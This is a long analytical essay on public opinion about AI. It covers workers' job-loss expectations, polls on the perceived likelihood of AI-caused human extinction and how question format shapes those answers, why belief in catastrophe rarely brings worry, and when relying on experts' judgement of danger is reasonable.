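The gap between 80% and 18% does not show that most workers are fooling themselves, because accurate beliefs can produce an even larger gap. Suppose AI will abolish one job in ten over the next decade, and everyone knows it. Everyone should then say that there will be fewer jobs. If workers also know whose jobs will go, 10% should expect to lose theirs, which leaves a gap of 90 percentage points. If they have no idea whose will go, each faces a 10% chance and nobody should call the loss likely, so the gap is 100 points.

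The polls differ in other ways too. Questions about the economy look ten or 20 years ahead, whereas the 18% figure covers five. Pew and Bentley-Gallup surveyed all adults, including pensioners, and Saad's question covers technology in general. Asking about family members may also change the result. In June 2026, 53% of 4,531 American adults told Reuters and Ipsos they feared that AI could threaten their own or a family member's livelihood, according to 劉 in *民調：過半美國人擔憂AI搶走工作 社會新鮮人受衝擊最大*. That is nearly twice Saad's figure, though fear for a livelihood is also broader than worry about a job becoming obsolete.

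A fairer comparison uses the same people's answers to the same question about themselves and about others. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026) makes this comparison with data from a December 2022 Pew survey. Among the 5,145 employed adults analyzed, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves.

Ford misleadingly calls these answers "concern". The question asked how large the impact would be, not whether it would be bad, so a programmer who expected AI to double her salary could also have answered "major". The data are also old, since Pew collected them within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when few people had tried a modern chatbot.

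### When is the gap a mistake?

Ford does not call the gap a bias. He argues that nobody yet knows how exposed any of the workers are, so nobody can say they are wrong to think themselves less exposed than others.

The objection also applies to a more refined measure, Ford's translation rate, which is how closely workers' expectations for themselves follow their expectations for everyone. The rate would be 1 if the workers who expected a major impact on others were exactly those who expected one on themselves. Ford estimates it at about 0.45. But the rate could be low even if every worker judged her own exposure perfectly. It would be zero, for example, if workers' views about the economy depended only on which news programmes they watched, and their choice of programme had nothing to do with their jobs.

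So Ford looks at how the rate changes with experience, assuming that people who use AI heavily can better judge what it can do. Their rate should be lower than other people's if they use what they know about AI's failings to reassure themselves, higher if seeing AI at work makes the threat more real to them, and the same if people simply tend to feel safer than others.

Ford found that among workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy users expected a major impact on themselves, compared with 49% of light users. Among workers who did not expect a major general impact, the figure was about 9% for both groups. Ford concludes that the gap between expected general and personal impact persists because of inexperience, and that other workers will come to see what heavy users already see.

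The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Ford compared different people at one moment, so he can't show that anybody's view changed with use. He concedes that workers who already connect AI with their jobs may use it more for that reason, and that heavy users may have jobs that AI affects more, in which case they could be right. The "heavy use" category is also odd for December 2022, since it includes the 35% of workers who used AI at least several times a day. Most of them were probably thinking of things like voice assistants and film recommendations, which would have taught them little about whether AI could do their jobs.

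Other results in the same data suggest that people take their circumstances into account, since a uniform sense of invulnerability would not produce the differences between age groups and industries. Workers over 65 were about 20 percentage points less likely to expect a major impact on themselves than workers under 30 who held the same view of the general impact, which is sensible for people close to retirement. Workers in information technology were about 16 points more likely to expect a major impact on themselves than workers in hospitality.

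The most direct way to answer the objection is to wait and see who loses a job. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist, surveyed 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 and reports the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI. Compared with the 18% who expect to lose their jobs, the 3% figure hints that workers are, if anything, too pessimistic, but the comparison is rough. Dixon surveyed only people who had work at the time, so he missed anyone who lost a job to AI and had not found another. Losses since 2023 are also a poor guide to the next five years if AI keeps improving, and workers often can't tell whether AI was the reason they lost a job.

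A better study would record workers' estimates and then follow the same workers for years. Gallup already surveys a panel of employees repeatedly and has found that the same employees are less engaged at work when they think their job is at risk. If Gallup also tracked which of them later lost their jobs, and why, it could compare fears with outcomes. Researchers could get a partial answer sooner by asking each worker to estimate both her own chance of losing her job to AI within five years and the percentage of workers who will lose theirs. In a representative sample, the averages should match, as in the Polish comparison with the average citizen. If they were 10% and 20%, at least one would be wrong, though the statistical effects that Harris and Hahn identified could explain part of the difference.

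*Other People's Problems*, a project presented in August 2026, narrows the comparison to colleagues and peers. Sociologists are asking music industry workers about AI's threat to their colleagues' jobs, and undergraduates about whether AI might erode their peers' academic skills. Early results support the prediction that participants will think themselves less at risk than their peers, but the researchers are still collecting data. Colleagues in the same trade face more similar risks than a country's whole workforce, so real differences in exposure would explain less of any gap between how people rate their own risk and their colleagues'.

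### The missing survey on catastrophe

No published survey appears to have asked people to rate both their own risk of catastrophic harm from AI and the risk to others like them, though some come close. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about AI in ten years, and they leaned slightly towards expecting that humans would no longer be able to control it. Some of its statements concern "me", such as AI knowing my secrets, and others concern "us", such as AI deciding about our death, but it never asks about the same harm in both forms. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had American voters and AI experts rate 18 dangers, including the collapse of civilization, by likelihood and impact on society, but did not compare participants' own risk with other people's.

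A survey could settle the question for selective catastrophes, and get around Ford's objection, by stating how many people the catastrophe kills. Researchers would ask a representative sample of adults to imagine that someone uses AI to design a virus, and that within ten years it kills one adult in ten in their country. Participants would estimate the chance that they would be among the dead. The scenario fixes the average risk, so the answers should average 10%, however unlikely such an epidemic may be. If they averaged 5%, participants as a group would be underestimating their risk by half. Random errors would not easily explain that result, because errors about small probabilities tend to push the average up. The researchers would have to use the mean rather than the typical answer, because if the virus killed mostly old people, the majority would be right to put their own risk below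 10%.

The question should ask only about the participant, with a separate question about family and friends. Another question should ask about someone of the same age and sex who lives nearby, to show whether participants who feel safe think people like them are safe too. To rule out effects of question order, researchers could ask half the sample about themselves and the other half about that similar person, but this is expensive. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a plausible assumption for a 100-point scale, a study would need about 10,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting the 1.20-point gap in Poland. About 1,000 in each half would be enough to detect a gap of 3.72 points.

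Some participants should read instead that AI kills everyone. If they rated their own chance of survival above their neighbours', they would be contradicting the scenario, in which nobody survives. Some might reject the premise, and researchers could ask them why. Another group should read about a natural virus that also kills one adult in ten. If the gap between how they rated their own risk and other people's was as large as it was for the AI-designed virus, it would have little to do with AI.

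## How likely do people think an AI catastrophe is, and does it worry them?

Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and about a quarter of voters call human extinction from AI likely. Far fewer treat AI as one of the issues that matter most to them. The share who see a danger varies so much with the question's wording that no single figure represents public opinion. But in both 2023 and 2026, pollsters found many people who gave extinction a substantial chance yet seemed fairly untroubled by it.

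### After the alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

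Together these groups make up 63% of adults. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes all of them as afraid, although they rated the risk, not their fear of it. "Moderate risk" also has no agreed size, so one person may mean 2% by it and another 40%.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Such answers are hard to interpret. The research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that people may be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel.

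Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order of concern among 2,051 adults surveyed in mid-September. Many kinds of misuse, such as an attack with an engineered virus, would be selective catastrophes, which make it easier for people to think they are safer than others. But "harm to humanity" is vague, and some respondents may have been thinking of fraud or faked videos.

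The September warnings don't seem to have changed opinion much, at least not immediately. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, and 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large, the three-point rise could plausibly be due to chance. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Neither question was about extinction, so people could have become more worried about that without changing these answers.

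YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among American liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Public First found a smaller political divide when it asked about risk. On the left, 72% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 61% on the right, and 17% of each side thought it almost certain.

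### Expecting extinction, voting on other things

An issue's salience is how highly a person ranks it among the things they worry about or vote on. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) compares the salience of AI with the belief that it will cause human extinction, using a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not list AI in their top two.

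Subtracting 25% from 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and listed AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about one in 18 listed AI. Expecting extinction therefore made hardly any difference to whether a voter called AI a top issue. (Rounding matters with numbers this small. The true share among those who expected extinction could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.)

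The "don't care" in the headline overstates the result. Voters could list only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third, behind prices and health care, would count as not caring. The poll was also taken before September, so the 6% may be out of date.

AI looks far more prominent in a survey of fears by Chapman University in California. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the same survey, reports that 51.9% of the 1,221 adults interviewed in April 2026 were afraid or very afraid of the first and 49.7% of the second. Respondents could say they feared corrupt officials, a world war and AI, whereas The Argument's voters had to choose. Both AI fears also concern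 harms well short of extinction.

AI entered the top ten in the ranking of Americans' fears for the first time in the same year that, according to Gazzetta, the researchers first included questions specifically about it. Marketplace presents AI as climbing the ranking, but Americans may have been just as afraid of it the year before.

### How the question changes the answer

In the spring of 2023, YouGov and Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults within weeks of each other and asked about extinction in different ways. The Rethink Priorities survey was the first of two.

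| Question | Answer counted | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to wipe out humanity, with no time limit? | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | At least moderately likely | 22% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 10 years? | At least moderately likely | 9% |
| Which of several causes is most likely to end humanity? | AI | 4% |

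These answers can all be sincere. A longer period gives extinction more time to happen, and someone who thinks AI could well end humanity may still think nuclear war is more likely to do so. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause. But the 44% deserves some suspicion, because some people in the poll that produced it probably used "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible". About 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said the same of an act of God, and 25% of an alien invasion.

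The questions also listed AI as a possible cause, so the answers don't show how many people already had it on their minds. Even with that reminder, only 5% of Britons in 2016 chose robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, according to YouGov (2023). In 2023, when newspapers carried many warnings about AI, the share who chose it was ten points higher than a year before. An open question, which asks people to name dangers in their own words, is a stricter test of whether AI is on their minds. But someone might never mention AI and still call it a serious threat when a pollster brings it up, so the share who name it unprompted doesn't measure how many people believe in the danger.

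In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, instead of using its earlier verbal scale. The answers of 2,407 respondents, weighted to represent American adults, had a mean of 26% and a median of 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. The mean is well above the median because some people gave very high estimates.

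These percentages are hard to reconcile with the earlier verbal answers. Rethink Priorities reported that in April, 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". If public opinion was the same in both months, and only half of adults gave answers below 15%, then at least 16% of adults would describe a chance of 15% or more as "not at all likely". The longer time limit explains some of this discrepancy. The April questions covered ten and 50 years, and a person could consistently expect extinction only after that. But so many people probably didn't have such a precise timeline in mind.

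Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median estimate of 70% among 89 attendees after a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. However, they had chosen to attend, and the question also covered severe disempowerment.

Taken at face value, the public's estimates imply a large personal exposure. If a 15% chance of extinction by 2100 is spread evenly over the years from 2023, a 20-year-old woman with 65 years left to live has a nearly 13% chance of dying that way.

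### From 2% to one in 30 million

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, found a much larger effect of format. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes its 2022 tournament, in which experts on global dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison.

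The graduates at first seemed to agree quite well with the specialists. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. They put the chance of extinction from any cause at 5%.

The institute then asked the same sample again, this time for odds. Respondents read ten examples of events with known chances, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing a person (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and filled in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than 2% and 100 times lower than the example odds for a lightning death.

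The institute changed two things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Percentages may push estimates up, because people who consider an event almost impossible often write 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero. The examples may have pulled estimates down, because a list of several very rare events suggests that a tiny number is the expected answer. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing one group the same examples as percentages and giving another group the "1 in X" format with only common events as examples, such as a die landing on five.

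The second answer isn't necessarily closer to what people really think. Someone who says 1 in 30 million is claiming to be almost certain that an unprecedented event won't happen, and few people have grounds for that. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee guessed, plausibly, that it would be smaller among experts, most of whom had considered the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities.

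A 2% chance of extinction from AI would be a serious threat to a young person's life, while she could sensibly ignore a chance of 1 in 30 million. Since the same group of people gave both answers, neither is a safe basis for saying that the public underestimates or overestimates its own danger.

High estimates can also mislead. When people say something is "fifty-fifty", they often mean they have no idea, and many write "50%" in a survey for the same reason. Researchers call this excess of 50s the fifty-fifty blip. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that the blip was a bigger problem for probabilities expressed in words alone than for those that included numbers.

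An average estimate of the risk can be high because people are alarmed or because some of them write 50% when they have no idea. If a fifth of respondents write 50% for that second reason and the rest give an average of 10%, the overall mean is 18%, and more than half of that figure comes from people who didn't know. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks people who give a 50% chance of living to a certain age whether they mean that the two outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure. Pollsters could ask a similar follow-up question about AI.

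Some stated probabilities can still be informative despite these problems. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note that people's answers to such questions in national surveys have proved useful for prediction. But someone estimating her chance of reaching 75 can draw on what she knows about her own health and how long her parents lived, and she has nothing comparable for estimating the chance of human extinction.

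### What alarming headlines do

If people form their opinions about extinction partly on the spot, recent news should affect those opinions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

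Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as biased algorithms, and their results suggest that it doesn't. In their experiments, a headline was enough to raise people's concern about catastrophe, so people do not simply shut out the idea. But an increase measured within a survey may fade by the next day, and people can become more concerned without changing their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

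A burst of alarming news about AI seems to have had little effect on everyday worry. Between Rethink Priorities' April and June 2023 surveys, prominent AI researchers and executives signed a statement that called for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, 59% of adults agreed with the statement, yet 68% worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all, compared with 72% in April. A randomly chosen adult from June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% would mean no difference.

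### Why belief may not bring worry

In the same June survey, half of adults put the chance of extinction at about 15% or more, and 68% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects on their own lives and on society. At least 18% must therefore have put the chance that high and still worried little or not at all. Because the worry question covered all of AI's negative effects, worry about extinction alone was probably even lower.

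Of the explanations for why people don't worry more about an AI catastrophe, the one with the most evidence from research on AI is that many people do not firmly believe their own estimates. Someone who had never thought about extinction until a pollster asked, and who would have given a far lower figure if the question had used another format, has little reason to worry about her answer. Rethink Priorities itself warned that questions about AI may produce "pseudo-opinions".

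People do not seem to have been exaggerating, however. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, because people who are embarrassed by their own opinion may be franker about other people's. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, while 9% of respondents held that view themselves. If anything, this hints that people played down their own beliefs, though they may just have overestimated how alarmed others were. Those who expected extinction within 50 years also tended to worry more, which suggests the answers were not pure noise.

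People tend to think more abstractly about psychologically distant events, such as those that are remote in time or hard to imagine happening. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed this idea in work unrelated to AI, and other researchers have applied it to climate change. It fits some of the findings on AI. More people expect extinction within 50 years than within ten, and Rethink Priorities found that worry was less closely linked to expecting extinction than to expecting AI to do more harm than good. It suggested that people find job losses easier to picture than extinction, but conceded that the question about harm and good may simply reflect everything people dislike about AI.

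Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, likewise thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The Argument's poll partly supports this, but only for jobs. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most impact.

If distance keeps worry down, people who use AI regularly might be expected to worry more, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the 2026 Chapman survey, 46% of weekly users feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. The surveys asked about different harms, and regular users were still an unusual group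 in 2023. In the Clearer Thinking study, vivid descriptions of AI's dangers barely raised concern. This is some evidence against the idea that distance keeps worry down, although a vivid description doesn't make an event seem any sooner.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** In the 1980s, the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski proposed that people push thoughts of their own death out of mind and defend themselves against reminders of it, an idea known as terror management theory. The supporting experiments had nothing to do with AI, and Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known results. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that the people most convinced of extinction will worry about it least, but Rethink Priorities found that they worried more. They might worry more still if they weren't avoiding the subject,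 but a survey of belief and worry can't test that.

Fatalists, who think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, may see no point in worrying about it. Researchers have studied fatalism about earthquakes and other natural hazards. Polling suggests that most Americans are not fatalists about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Agreeing with a pollster is easy, so some of these people may be fatalists, but people who thought the outcome was fixed would have little reason to favor measures that slow AI down.

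A person can think that governments could prevent an AI catastrophe but that she can't. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. Discussing the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill most of humanity, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One interview isn't evidence of what the public thinks, but his reasoning is sensible. Worrying about a house fire is useful if it makes someone buy a smoke alarm, but a household can't buy protection against extinction, and worry that leads to no precaution only makes life worse.

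This explanation fits better than fatalism with the finding that people worry little day to day but strongly support regulation. It may also help explain why so few voters list AI as a top issue. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, so even voters who care mostly about AI may not know which party to vote for.

The best supporting evidence is a 1987 review of research on Americans' reactions to the threat of nuclear war. The psychologist Susan Fiske found that most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it, while antinuclear activists tended to believe that citizens could influence the outcome. If the same is true of AI, then among people who give extinction a 20% chance, those who think they can help prevent it should worry more than those who don't. But that pattern could also arise because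 people who are already worried look for something they can do.

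## When is it reasonable to let experts judge a danger for you?

Airline passengers rarely estimate the chance that their plane will crash. They don't inspect the engines or ask how long the pilot slept, and most couldn't interpret what they found. They assume that engineers, pilots and regulators have judged the danger and kept it low. Accepting the judgement of experts or institutions about a danger in place of one's own is called delegated trust. Passengers still make a judgement, but it is about the people and institutions they rely on.

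Everyday life requires delegated trust. Someone who drinks a glass of tap water relies on chemists, plumbers and inspectors she will never meet. She may judge her personal exposure to be very low because she thinks they have made the water safe for everyone. This isn't comparative optimism, since she doesn't think she is safer than her neighbours. Whether she is right depends on whether those people deserve her trust.

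### Does trust make a danger look smaller?

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. Someone who knows little about pesticides would go by her opinion of the authorities that regulate them, while a cyclist could judge the dangers of cycling for herself. The researchers asked 91 people to rate 25 hazardous technologies and activities on their risks and benefits to society, the participants' own knowledge of each, and their confidence in the authorities that managed it.

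Siegrist and Cvetkovich found a strong correlation between trust and perceived risk for hazards that participants knew little about. The more people trusted the authorities, the less risk and the more benefit they saw. For hazards they knew well, the correlation was not significant. But in a sample of 91, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak one.

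A much larger study did not find the same pattern. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people the same questions about a longer list of 33 risks. The participants were American online workers and students in Germany and the Netherlands. People who trusted the authorities more again saw less risk. One standard deviation more trust went with 0.15 standard deviations less perceived risk among people who felt they knew little about a risk, and 0.18 less among those who felt they knew a lot. The difference is tiny, but it is in the opposite direction to the original finding. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the first result may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that people now depend less on authorities because the internet gave them other sources.

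The results varied by risk. Asteroid impacts, which few people know much about, fitted the original theory, but bicycles showed the reverse. Neither study included AI. Pauer and colleagues also found that trust mattered slightly more to people who felt they had too little control over a danger. They had not planned that analysis in detail beforehand, so the finding needs to be tested in a new study.

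Both studies asked about risk to a whole country, and neither shows that trust reduces anyone's sense of personal danger. Fear of nuclear power may itself lead someone to distrust the people who run it. Siegrist (2021) concedes in *Trust and Risk Perception* that most research in the field consists of surveys, which reveal little about causes. Trust can also make a danger look larger. If an agency warns that a heatwave will kill people, those who trust it most have the most reason to be alarmed.

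### Good intentions and a good record

A patient may believe that her surgeon wants the best for her, or that he is good at operating. Either belief can be true without the other, since a kind surgeon may have shaky hands and a skilled one may recommend operations because they pay well. Earle and Siegrist, in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* (2008), reserve "trust" for the belief that someone shares one's values or intentions, and use "confidence" for the expectation, based on past performance, that things will go as they should.

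Shared values seem to affect how people see a hazard. In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) surveyed students in Zurich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted a model in which people trust those who hold similar values and then see more benefit and less risk in the technology.

An expert who shares a person's values can still get the numbers wrong. A campaigner and a voter may both care about a river and both misjudge how much of a chemical would poison it. Before accepting an expert's estimate of a danger, people need reason to think the expert can estimate it accurately. Values matter more for judging whether the expert will report the estimate honestly, and for deciding whether to accept the danger. An engineer can calculate that a dam has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing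 each year, but whether the families living below it should accept that chance also depends on values.

### Losing trust and winning it back

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that conflicts over hazards came from distrust, not from public ignorance or irrationality. He thought this distrust was a side effect of open, participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social change. He used the term "asymmetry principle" for the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create. His research on nuclear energy found that bad news reduced people's trust much more than good news raised it.

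Later studies found the same asymmetry but attributed part of it to people's existing beliefs. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in the regulation of genetically modified food. Bad events again had more effect than good ones overall. But British opinion leaned against such food, and people with clear views for or against it interpreted events to suit those views. Bad events still had more effect only among people with intermediate attitudes.

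In two surveys about the nuclear and food industries, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who initially distrusted an industry still trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also saw its good news as less positive. A scandal may therefore do limited damage to a trusted institution, while one that has lost people's trust will struggle to regain it by behaving well. Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question the popular idea that society as a whole has entered a "posttrust" age.

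Where disasters are rare, a reasonable person will lose confidence quickly and regain it slowly. Suppose a traveller is unsure whether an airline is careful, with one crash in ten million flights, or careless, with one in a million. A crash is ten times as likely if the airline is careless, so a single crash should multiply her odds of carelessness by ten. A safe landing is almost equally likely either way, so it should barely change those odds. With these invented figures, it would take about 2.6 million safe flights to return the odds to their level before the crash.

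She may also never regain it, because people who avoid a danger stop learning about it. Someone who gives up tap water after a contamination scare gets no daily evidence that the water is safe again.

### Two experts who disagree

Suppose two engineers inspect the cracks in an apartment building, and one tells the residents to leave at once while the other says the cracks are harmless. Residents who need an engineer to assess the cracks don't know enough to settle the disagreement themselves.

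According to the philosopher John Hardwig, a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Other philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, have held that people may accept what they hear unless they have a reason not to. That rule doesn't help the resident, because the engineers contradict each other and she can't believe both. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence she could use while remaining a layperson: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

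She doesn't know enough about concrete to check the engineers' arguments directly, but she can watch them argue. If the engineer who wants her to leave answers every objection and his rival answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman considers this reasonable but delicate evidence, since a quick and fluent speaker may only be well coached. The better engineer may also leave an objection unanswered because a proper reply would take an hour.

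People can rely on third parties to appraise engineers, and most do so through degrees and licences. How much a credential proves depends on how its holder earned it. A pilot has to fly a plane in front of an examiner, so the licence is evidence of a skill the examiner has seen. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. If examiners hold the same mistaken beliefs as their students, a certificate shows only that the students learned those beliefs.

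An expert's interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. The resident may find out that the reassuring engineer works for the building's owner. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The reports were economic analyses, so they were more about whether the drugs were worth their cost than whether they were dangerous. Companies may also have paid for analyses only of their most promising drugs, in which case the reports could all have been accurate. An interest is a reason to give a claim less weight, but doesn't show that it is false. A claim that goes against the expert's interest is more believable, so if the owner's own engineer says the building is unsafe, the resident has good reason to leave.

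Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a layperson can often check an expert's answers even if she couldn't have worked them out herself, because many questions become easy with time. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose a faulty engine can tell whether the car starts after the mechanic has repaired it. Experts with proven records can then vouch for others, including the people they train.

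Judging experts by their track records works much less well for rare dangers. Suppose one hydrologist gives a town a 1% chance of a severe flood each year and another gives it 0.1%. Thirty years then pass without a severe flood. The chance of that was 74% if the first hydrologist was right and 97% if the second was. A resident who initially thought both equally likely to be right should now be only about 57% confident in the second.

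### Why a hundred experts can count as one

People rely most readily on the remaining source of evidence, the agreement of other experts. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when a majority, such as nine out of ten doctors saying a treatment is safe, is less decisive than it seems.

Suppose a doctor looks at a mole and calls it harmless. Her opinion is worth something to the patient because doctors say this more often about harmless moles than about dangerous ones. The ratio between those two chances measures the strength of the evidence:

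P(she says "harmless" | harmless) / P(she says "harmless" | dangerous)

With invented figures of 90% and 30%, the ratio is 3. A patient who thought the mole equally likely to be harmless or dangerous should now be 75% confident that it is harmless. If another doctor then agrees, the patient should multiply the ratio by a further one:

P(he agrees with her | harmless) / P(he agrees with her | dangerous)

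If he examines the mole separately and is just as accurate, this ratio is also 3. The combined ratio is 9, and the patient's confidence rises to 90%.

But if he only copies her verdict from the file, he will agree whether she is right or wrong, so the further ratio is 1 and the patient's confidence stays at 75%. Ninety-eight more doctors who copied the file would not change it either. Goldman compares such experts to a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes, and to people who pass on a rumour.

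A doctor who sometimes disagrees with his colleagues can still add no evidence when he agrees with them. This happens if he agrees equally often when they are right and when they are wrong, say 80% of the time. His agreement is evidence only if he is more likely to agree with a correct verdict than with a mistaken one. He can still take his colleague's opinion into account. If he reads her notes, examines the mole himself, and agrees with 95% of her correct "harmless" verdicts and 76% of her mistaken ones, the patient's confidence rises to 79%, though an independent opinion would raise it much more.

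For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock's bestselling childcare manual helped spread the advice from the 1950s, and researchers later found that sleeping on the front increased the risk of cot death. If a mother had consulted three doctors who all took the advice from the same books, she might have heard the same answer each time without getting any new evidence from the second and third.

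Experts rarely depend completely on one another for their views, and Goldman accepts that scientists who criticize each other's work are often independent enough for their agreement to carry weight. When almost all of them agree, a layperson may be right to follow them. When they are more evenly divided, the smaller group may deserve more weight if its members are more reliable or reached their views more independently. A layperson seldom knows enough about the experts' reliability or independence to judge which group deserves more weight, and the same difficulty arises when AI experts disagree about extinction.

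### What makes delegated trust reasonable

Most people never investigate the experts they rely on. An airline passenger has probably not looked up any accident statistics, but she still has some evidence, because she would have heard if airliners crashed every week. She is relying on the absence of bad news, which is good evidence only when people would hear about a failure.

It is fairly safe to rely on experts' judgment of the dangers of commercial aviation, because they get frequent feedback, outsiders can see their record, independent people check their work, and somebody answers for mistakes. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so experts who misjudge a common danger soon find out. Crashes are impossible to hide, and in many countries investigators who work for neither the airline nor the regulator look for the cause and publish their findings. Airlines have to compensate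 the families of the dead, and pilots have a very strong reason to be right because they are on board.

Experts need feedback to improve, and other people need to see their record to know whether they have. Independent checks matter most where feedback is slow. If a drug's side effects take 20 years to appear, for example, a second team may find an error before patients are harmed. Holding experts accountable for errors gives them a motive to look for mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has, so a company that would be ruined by a disaster may still have no idea how likely the disaster is.

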